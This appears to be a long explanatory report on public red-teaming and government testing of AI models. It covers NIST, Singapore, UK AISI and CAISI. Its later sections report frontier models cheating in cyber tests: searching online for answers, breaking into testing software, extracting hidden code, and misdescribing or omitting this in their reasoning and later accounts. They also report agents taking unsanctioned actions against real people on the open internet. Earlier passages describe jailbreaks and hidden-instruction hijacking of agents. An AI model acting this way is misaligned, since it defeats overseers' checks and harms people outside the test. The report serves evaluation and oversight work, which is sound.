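The applications had three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious ones. A television guide had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, much as another chatbot might have to protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect the user's diet, which stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods. These stand-ins let NIST repeat a test safely with members of the public. However, a chatbot that protects a plot twist may still reveal a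 password. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) left that question to be examined in each round of testing.

An application could fail either by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content. A chatbot that refused every request would therefore do badly, though it would not have in the pilot for Singapore's Litmus.

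Each application went through three levels of testing:

1. *Model testing* uses a fixed script, to confirm that the application does what its developer claims. The meal planner's script had eight prompts, including one for Fourth of July hamburgers, "the more raw, the better". Every application gets the same questions, so the test is easy to repeat, but a script can't follow up a suspicious answer.
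2. *Red-teaming* uses people who try to make the application fail, for example by getting the travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. They can adapt to each answer, and so show what a determined opponent could achieve. Their results don't show how often an ordinary user would run into the same failure, or whether the application does anyone any good.
3. *Field testing* uses people with an ordinary goal, such as planning a trip they might take. Afterwards they fill in a questionnaire, which asks, among other things, how likely they are to take the trip. It can reveal whether people would act on bad advice. But users can't report a mistake they didn't notice, so trained annotators also read the conversations.

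Any US resident aged 18 or over could sign up for the red-teaming, and 457 people enrolled, according to Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, give results for three applications, based on 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk:

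| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | **6.30** |
| Red-teaming | **2.88** | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | **4.29** | 2.80 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because each column covers a different application doing a different job. An application's overall score is the highest, or worst, score in its column, shown in bold. Each level of testing produced the worst score for a different application, so leaving out any level would have made one application look safer.

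The meal planner did far worse on eight scripted prompts than with people who were trying to break it, which is the most puzzling result. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations: users may have missed faults that the annotators caught, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. With so few prompts, chance could also explain much of the gap. The researchers decline to rank the models because they had not yet calculated margins of error.

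Judging the conversations was difficult even with subjects as simple as spoilers and recipes. NIST reports that trained annotators, asked whether an application had broken its rules, answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in another 111 cases, about one in seven. NIST's calibrated count has 49 violations in 267 judgements. Annotators will probably struggle more with political bias or medical advice.

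### Thirty chosen attackers

Testers drawn from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot took part in a second red-teaming event in October 2024, held alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. Humane Intelligence and a US government partner, which Kennedy and colleagues do not name, ran the event and divided the testers into two teams. Four companies or other owners had volunteered office software built on generative AI, with functions such as making videos and answering questions about a set of documents.

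The teams tried to make the software fail in six ways taken from NIST's list of generative AI risks, and they judged whether the list was a useful guide for attackers. Organisers seldom ask testers to criticise the categories they work with, though a vague category can make a count as inaccurate as careless judging can.

Kennedy and colleagues call the results scientifically significant but give no figures for them. One tester's account, *Red Teaming 2*, describes collaborating to exploit all four systems and talking with engineers from Microsoft, Meta and other developers. Those conversations may have been as useful as the attacks, since an engineer who watches an attack can ask how it works. But without figures, outsiders can't judge whether 30 selected people in one room find more than several hundred at home. A permanent programme would need to know this before deciding whom to recruit.

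### Singapore and the limits of English

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's technology industry, held a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias in Asia with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine countries took part, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and another 308 people participated online.

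Before the testing, the experts worked out which biases mattered most in their own countries. India's group added caste to the standard categories, and South Korea's added physical appearance. Each group then tested three of four models (Claude, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION) under code names, in English and in a regional language. IMDA asked the experts to write as ordinary users, not attackers. They scored higher for covering many kinds of bias, exploring each in depth and not repeating themselves. Failures that took only one prompt also scored higher, because these are easier to turn into a benchmark.

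At the in-person event, participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Online, participants flagged 3,104 and the annotators accepted 1,887. About 86 per cent of the successful in-person attempts took a single prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well.

Regional languages accounted for 69 per cent of the in-person successes and English for 31 per cent. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' command of each language affected the result. The figures are hard to interpret without the number of attempts in each language. If testers had written 69 per cent of their prompts in regional languages, equally good safeguards would have produced the same split. Gender bias was the largest category, with 26 per cent of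 the successes, but five of the nine countries had put gender among their main concerns, so more people were looking for it.

A second challenge, in 2026, provides a better comparison. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secret strings from simulated applications. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret in English, but got it from the same application in Khmer as soon as they asked whether it knew any special words. This is a single case, but the application and the tester were the same, and no annotator had to decide whether the attack had worked. The challenge also showed that the same prompt could fail to extract a secret on one attempt and succeed on another.

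### Who decides what a failure is

Most accounts of these events come from the people who ran them. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is a partial exception. It is a joint study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that helped to host the 2023 contest at DEF CON. The study draws on interviews with 26 people and observations of three public events, including that contest. Interviews are a good way to learn what practitioners argue about, but they can't establish how many reported flaws developers fixed.

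The study follows a wide range of participants, including community college students, local election officials, scientists and people with disabilities. One organiser told the researchers that a public competition made sense because a broad range of people has to keep redefining safety. But a broad range of people will disagree about what counts as a failure. In February 2024, Google's Gemini depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races, a side effect of an attempt to make its pictures less biased. Some critics objected to the inaccuracy, while others thought that a model should not simply repeat the biases of the past. The people who write the rules for a contest that counts failures have to settle such arguments in advance.

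Singh and colleagues also object that the public tests systems only after companies have built them and made the important decisions. They ask whether these events protect the public or use it as a resource. They think AI red-teaming is too narrow. Military and security red teams examine the organisation behind a system as well as the system, because disasters often grow out of routine practices. Prompting might reveal that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, but not that the company's staff had known about it for months. The researchers still value the events as public education, and want developers to be accountable for how they respond to the findings.

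Kennedy and colleagues, who include staff of Humane Intelligence and IMDA, do not reply to these objections directly. They cite the study in support of public testing and argue that relying on a company's internal red team is worse. An internal team may lack diversity, know too much about the system, or use the company's definition of harm instead of its users'. A public event can recruit from a whole country, and a public partner helps civil society keep some control of the agenda. It also gives small firms testing they could not otherwise afford.

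This is a reasonable answer to the objection about how failure is defined, at least for Singapore, where the experts drew up their own list of biases before testing began. It doesn't answer the other two objections. The Singaporean experts had no say in how companies built the models, and none of the three exercises that Kennedy and colleagues compare came with a stated duty for developers to fix what the testers found. Their claim that the approach produces meaningful results also needs more support, since their paper doesn't report how many failures any of the exercises found.

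### What a permanent programme would need

Public exercises have shown that varied testers find problems that scripts and engineers overlook, which is a good reason to hold more of them. An annual festival could bring in such testers, but a permanent programme could also keep some conditions constant, as the Khmer comparison did, and so measure change. It could also publish results sooner. ARIA's red-teamers finished in October 2024 and NIST published its report in November 2025, by which time a buyer would have been choosing among newer models.

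A programme that wants to measure change needs a stable pool of testers. If 300 people find 60 flaws in spring and 600 find 90 in autumn, nobody can tell whether the model has improved. A paid panel that returns for every round would help, but its members would get better with practice. The programme could correct for this by also having them attack an old open-weight model that never changes. Suppose the panel breaks Heron, the imaginary coding model, in 30 of 100 timed sessions in spring and 36 in autumn, while its successes against the old model rise from 40 to 60. Heron has probably become harder to break, even though the testers broke it more often. The programme would also need newcomers, because a panel eventually runs out of ideas, and it should report their results separately. All of this takes a lot of work, and IMDA found human testing and annotation so demanding that it is looking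 for ways to automate them.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and websites. They made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked each of the 13 models at least once. When researchers tried the successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A platform with limited time should therefore collect repeatable attacks that succeed against the most robust models and run them against each new release.

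A government-run platform should run each attack several times, because Singapore's applications behaved erratically. It should also be slow to publish its collection of attacks. NIST planned to release ARIA's conversations in anonymised form, which would help researchers but could also put the attacks into training data.

Testers also need legal protection. At organised events they attack with the developer's permission, but someone who tries the same attack at home may be breaking the terms of service, and could lose their account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls on developers to promise not to punish good-faith research. A permanent programme could write such a promise into its agreements with developers, specifying which systems and methods it covers. The promise would have to exclude some conduct, such as taking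 real customers' data or publishing working instructions for a weapon. Protecting only registered testers would be simpler to administer, but would leave out ordinary users who find a serious flaw by accident and want to report it.

Developers should have to respond to reports. Singh and colleagues regard accountable responses as essential, and people are more likely to keep volunteering if they learn what happened to their reports. One workable rule would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to fix the flaw, dispute it or explain publicly why it will stay. The platform would then rerun the attack to check any fix. To protect developers from weak reports, someone outside the company should screen them before the 60 days begin. In Singapore, annotators rejected about two in five of the answers that participants had flagged.

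## What government institutes have learned from repeated testing

Government institutes can run the same tests on successive models, unlike the organisers of one-off public events. The fullest public records of this testing come from UK AISI and from CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST. Both have measured rapid growth in model abilities that could help criminals, but there is much less evidence that safeguards are improving.

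### Britain's first two years

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. Staff normally ran each task ten times on each model.

The institute grades its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. Apprentice-level tasks require one to three years in the job. In late 2023, models succeeded on these less than 9 per cent of the time, and two years later the best ones succeeded 50 per cent of the time. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could do any of the expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

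The charts show only the best result so far, so the line would stay level even if the newest models did worse. The scores also depend on the scaffold, meaning the instructions and tools that testers build around a model. In one experiment, staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold, and the same model then scored nearly ten percentage points higher. If testers improve their scaffolds between models, part of the apparent progress comes from the scaffolds.

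The institute tests biology and chemistry with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best model scored about 60 per cent higher than the experts in biology in relative terms, which works out at roughly 61 per cent of the marks.

Knowing the answers is different from being able to do the work, so the institute also studied what people could do with a model's help. Non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure with viruses, some using leading AI models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of the success rates was smaller. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54 per cent of the AI group had succeeded.

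Laboratory trials confirmed that some AI-written plans were feasible, but models still couldn't design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use, from start to finish. AI models also grade the answers to many of the institute's science questions, and the institute is still working out how to check their grading.

The results on safeguards are the hardest to interpret. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it has tested. Finding one that sought help with biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

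Seven hours is a real obstacle for a casual criminal, especially as the institute expects a novice to take far longer. But the comparison covers only two systems. The first fell to an attack that was already public, while the expert had to invent the attack on the second, so the difference in time depends partly on what other people had published. Biology is also one of the areas developers defend most heavily, and the institute often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects. The time taken also does not show whether the answers would have been accurate or whether a novice could have followed them.

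More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In data from a public attack contest, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concludes that how well safeguards work depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

### Open models and a moving frontier

The cyber results soon went out of date. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on UK AISI's hardest cybersecurity tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in 2 of 10 attempts. No model completed a second simulation involving an industrial control system. The institute has few tasks at the hardest level (eight in the 70-task set it uses for comparisons over time), so the three-point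 gap between the two models probably means little.

Both models are closed, so their developers can monitor customers and ban them, which nobody can do with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) therefore estimates how soon the same abilities become available without such controls. Staff matched each open model with the closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases.

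The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On the 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, with ten runs and a limit of 100 million tokens, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

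Price matters too, since an attacker can repeat a cheap attempt many times. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, though DeepSeek didn't get as far.

A shorter lag between open and closed models doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. The best closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so an open model that matched February's best closed model was further behind in June than it would have been without that improvement. UK AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will improve as sharply. It tested only two open models, without special elicitation, so it may have slightly underestimated both. Its simulated networks also lack active defenders. The institute has since found models cheating in all of its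 cyber evaluations, which makes every success rate of this kind harder to interpret.

### CAISI's private tests and public reviews

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI became the first companies to agree to give the American centre access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two earlier agreements continued in updated form.

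NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models still unreleased. Developers frequently supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed, as the imaginary Heron's developer did. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few private testers could offer.

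The public has seen only a small part of this work. CAISI and UK AISI published the results of joint tests they ran on a Claude model and an OpenAI model before the models' release in late 2024. CAISI's public reviews from September 2025 to September 2026 were all of Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons. President Trump instructed CAISI to publish such reviews in his AI Action Plan, and testing a model with public weights doesn't require the developer's permission.

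| Model | Released | Review published | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier overall |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026 |
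| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Better than GLM-5.2, well behind leading US models |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The first review in the series, of three DeepSeek models, had political overtones. In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates". But the review also found that, when testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

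CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but its results have not always favoured American products. In its 2025 review, it found that an American model cost less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven tests.

The review of V4 Pro is also the best public example of what a government tester can add to a developer's own figures. DeepSeek said the model was about as good as American ones released two months earlier. CAISI estimated the lag at eight months. It had committed to its tests beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

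V4 Pro scored within two points of Claude Opus 4.6 or beat it on all five science and mathematics tests. But it scored 46 per cent to Opus's 63 on a largely private set of reasoning puzzles, and 44 to 60 on CAISI's own unpublished programming test. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove contamination, because the private tests also measured different skills. V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on a cybersecurity test drawn from a university's challenge site, and test secrecy can't fully explain that gap.

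### Two governments test Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the release. The two institutes ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It presents 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Partial progress counts, and K3 scored 32 per cent against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models achieved the worst outcome for a victim, an attack that lets the intruder run any code, on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 achieved it on none. By the earlier rule of thumb, K3's true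 success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, and all the flaws were in one piece of software.

The other test was The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Most importantly, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The other nine must have ended at around step 15 on average. One success in ten is weak evidence about the true rate, which could be below 1 per cent or above 40, but an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it a way in. They add that the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its designers included on purpose.

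For the comparison, the institutes switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models. K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores are therefore a reasonable measure of the models' ability, but they don't reliably show how much help a criminal could get, because customers use the American models with those outer safeguards on.

Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reports. Defenders had learned what to expect a few days before the planned date, but neither government could make Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, delay the release.

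### DualChem

Under an agreement from February 2025, CAISI worked with Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark's 600 questions, which experts chose and PhD-level reviewers checked. DualChem concentrates on ambiguous questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, where the same method could make a useful or a dangerous material, whereas most earlier tests ask for something plainly harmful.

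Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. They were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. More worryingly, models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered even when they had recognised that it could serve a harmful purpose. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

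Scale describes the benchmark as a way to study uplift, which is how much a model adds to what its user could already do. Accuracy alone can't measure uplift, because a correct answer adds nothing if the user could have found it in a textbook. UK AISI's study of non-experts therefore included a comparison group. CAISI has also begun work on measuring uplift, and NIST is taking comments on its draft guidance for doing so until February 2027.

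The partnership divided the work sensibly. The government chose chemistry, Scale built the questions, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government must do the analysis and make the policy decisions. But the first benchmark took 20 months, and Scale's other customers include AI developers. Fenkell stresses that the questions are held out from the models. However, if Scale tested closed models in the usual way, their developers' servers have received all 600 questions.

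### When two laboratories run the same test

CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified, the public programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolds and token limits. In UK AISI's scaffold experiment, scores for the same model on the same tasks differed by nearly ten points. A gap that large would be enough to reverse the order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI's scores were two points apart.

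Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have worked on this by testing together. Their July 2025 exercise covered agents in areas such as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes its purpose as advancing methods. An agent's score depends on more of the tester's choices than a chatbot's does, including which tools the agent gets and how long it may run. A joint exercise makes those choices visible. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practices.

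Before trusting its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI checked that it could reproduce the developer's own score on one public science test, a simple precaution that other laboratories could copy. If the scores hadn't matched, CAISI would have suspected a fault in its set-up. This check catches a badly installed model but not a poor scaffold, because the test's questions require no tools.

Agreement between laboratories is most convincing when they use different tests. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had about the same cyber ability as Opus 4.6, and UK AISI found the same on its short tasks. The two institutes share some methods and may share blind spots, such as testing on networks without defenders. Their agreement still makes it less likely that either result came from quirks in one institute's testing.

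### Who has access, who sets the questions and who publishes

Government institutes work alongside private evaluators and developers' own red teams. The private evaluators, which include companies and non-profits, test models for clients or for the public. All three groups have now examined GLM-5.3.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Twelve days later, Anthropic reported that simple techniques had got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The private company Irregular recorded the model succeeding in multi-stage attacks and violating its instructions, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good at writing attack code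 as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*.

All four could test the model freely because Z.ai had published its weights. Anthropic's report adds that the same attacks failed on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. One would expect a competitor of Z.ai to publish such results, so it is useful that testers with no product to sell also found the model highly capable. Together, the four testers' findings also superseded the Kimi K3 result within weeks. In July, the best open model tested could not complete a full attack on any of 41 browser flaws. By September, Anthropic described an open model that could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done in April.

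With closed models, the three kinds of tester have very different positions:

| | Government institutes | Developers' red teams | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to closed models** | By voluntary agreement, often before release and with fewer safeguards | Full access to their own | Whatever the developer or another client arranges |
| **Who sets the questions** | The institute, with other agencies or contractors | The company | The evaluator, or whoever pays for the test |
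| **Who can publish** | The institute, within its agreements and secrecy rules | The company | The evaluator, within its contract |
| **Main advantage** | Secret knowledge and no product to sell | Can test during training and fix faults at once | Free to specialise and try new methods |

The groups that test models depend on one another. UK AISI uses a method from METR, a non-profit evaluator, to measure how long a task a model can manage. It also worked with Irregular to show that agents need large token budgets. Even in its full review of GLM-5.2, CAISI lists the developer's own results among its sources.

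Government testers can also help a developer's team directly. *Our 2025 year in review*, by UK AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks. UK AISI has since begun testing the monitors that companies use to watch their own AI agents. Outsiders can't do this without a company's cooperation, which gives them a reason to be tactful in public. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name the models or companies behind its results, though the institute has named them in some published cyber tests.

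### Would a standing platform replace the institutes?

Britain arguably already has a platform for continuous adversarial testing under another name. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes UK AISI's work as "continuous evaluation", before and after deployment. The institute has permanent staff, private test items, simulated networks and its own testing software, Inspect, and its red teams attack the systems they test. But it lacks a regular programme that covers every important model and names the models when it publishes results.

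The case for replacing the institutes is that a single facility with one set of rules would treat all developers alike. NIST has tested face recognition that way for years, whereas the institutes negotiate with each company separately. But a new facility would have to recruit people with security clearances and persuade companies to hand over unreleased models with the safeguards off, and CAISI has spent years doing both. NIST has kept CAISI rather than replace it, and gave AITE, its programme with hidden data, to a separate division.

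A platform that serves the institutes looks more practical. Much of their work is now repetitive because each new Chinese model goes through many of the same tasks as the last. A shared facility could run those tasks on each new model and update and keep the old scores, while specialists looked for new attacks. The joint test of Kimi K3 was a small version of this, in which both governments drew conclusions from the same simulated network. Buyers could also use such a facility. CAISI has agreed to support testing for the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing.

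Countries with little testing capacity might gain the most. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviews 24 countries and finds that most have fairly well-prepared institutions but are weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The review comes from a World Internet Conference programme, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and Western universities. It calls for evaluation tools that more countries can use.

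Separating the routine work from the specialists has drawbacks. More people would handle the secret items, and the specialists might stop reading transcripts, where testers often discover that a score is wrong. A permanent facility that runs dangerous tests all year also needs strong containment. UK AISI itself failed to maintain such containment in 2026, when agents under test acted against real people and organisations.

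### What the record cannot show

Access to closed models is still voluntary, as Tom's Hardware notes about the American agreements, so a developer can decline or offer less than the testers want. UK AISI often can't fine-tune the models it tests, although an attacker who stole the weights could. The companies that cooperate may also be the most careful, in which case the record for closed models makes the industry look safer than it is.

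Institutes also have little time for testing. CAISI's full reviews of Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each appeared about a month after the model's release, so anyone could have been using the model by then. The review of Kimi K3 took a week and covered much less. UK AISI needed two weeks of concentrated work on one kind of risk in one model to gain ten points from a better scaffold. That work would take up about half of the 30 days that the US order of June 2026 allows before release.

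Nobody appears to have shown, by comparing tested models with untested ones, that government testing prevented any harm. The closest evidence is that developers fixed weaknesses UK AISI reported, but nobody knows whether criminals would have found the same ones. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours doesn't show that testing prevented harm, because several companies were independently adding new layers of protection over the same period.

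A fair comparison would be difficult because models whose developers volunteer for testing probably differ in other ways from those whose developers refuse. An institute could instead compare kinds of misuse within one model. It would choose at random which of several less dangerous kinds to red-team before release, then count how often each kind of attack succeeded afterwards. The developer would have to agree not to put extra effort into the chosen kinds until the institute had reported its findings.

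## When the tested system breaks the rules of the test

A score means little if the model achieved it by a method the testers meant to block. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried such methods in cyber tests. A week later it discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people on the open internet. The evidence comes from incident reports, mostly written by the organisations whose tests went wrong, and from the studies that followed.

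### Cheating in cyber tests

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The line can look odd in a hacking test, where the model is supposed to break into something. Heron, the imaginary coding model, would be doing its job if it broke into the copied server and fetched the planted file, but cheating if it broke into the computer that runs the test and found the file's contents there. Even a secret test bank doesn't prevent cheating, because cheating happens during the test rather than in training, where contamination happens.

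To find cheating, the institute had another AI model read the transcript of each run and mark any action that broke the rules. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating that people had already found to estimate how much it missed. It still misses some, so the resulting rates are minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

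If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and the institute concludes that a developer's training methods matter a great deal. The usual shortcuts were looking for the solution online, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

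When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said a forbidden action was permitted, which may have been a misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable than these answers. Opus 4.7 chooses when to reason in writing, and in 87 per cent of its cheating cases it wrote no reasoning, according to The Decoder. In 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action. At other times a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

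People therefore still have to read transcripts. UK AISI does this for every ability score it publishes, and as far as it knows, no successful cheat has inflated one. But the institute worries that pressure to keep up with new releases will leave testers too little time to read them.

### What cheating does to a score

Even testers who catch every cheat have to decide how to score those runs. Suppose Heron fetches the file honestly in 20 of 100 runs, fails in 50 and cheats in 30. If staff count the cheats as failures, Heron's success rate is 20 per cent. If they count them as successes, it is 50 per cent, and if they discard those runs, it is 20 out of 70, or 29 per cent. Staff who discard them are assuming that Heron would have succeeded as often on those runs as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard.

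METR (2026), the non-profit evaluator, ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results METR estimates a time horizon, as UK AISI does, but for a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

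| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The remaining interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. It used the long-term trend in AI abilities and other benchmark scores, supplied by the model's developer, OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

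A safety platform that counts every cheat as a failure can hide a danger, because a criminal has no reason to follow the rules of a test. If Heron gets the file by breaking into the testing software, it has shown a hacking ability that officials should know about, even though the task was meant to measure a different ability. Copying the answer from a website would show very little. A platform should publish one score that counts cheats as failures and another that counts them as successes, and describe the cheats separately.

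### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI's study of cheating, published on 21 July 2026, described one case that should have served as a warning. Staff had set up a cyber test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, and the model kept trying. Eventually it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute says it could have worked if those systems had been less secure. Four days after the study was published, the same combination of a hard task, faulty instructions and open internet access occurred again, with worse results.

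According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking tests, with an existing one. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Of these, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation, and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Staff had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capability. Both choices were standard in the institute's cyber tests.

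In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

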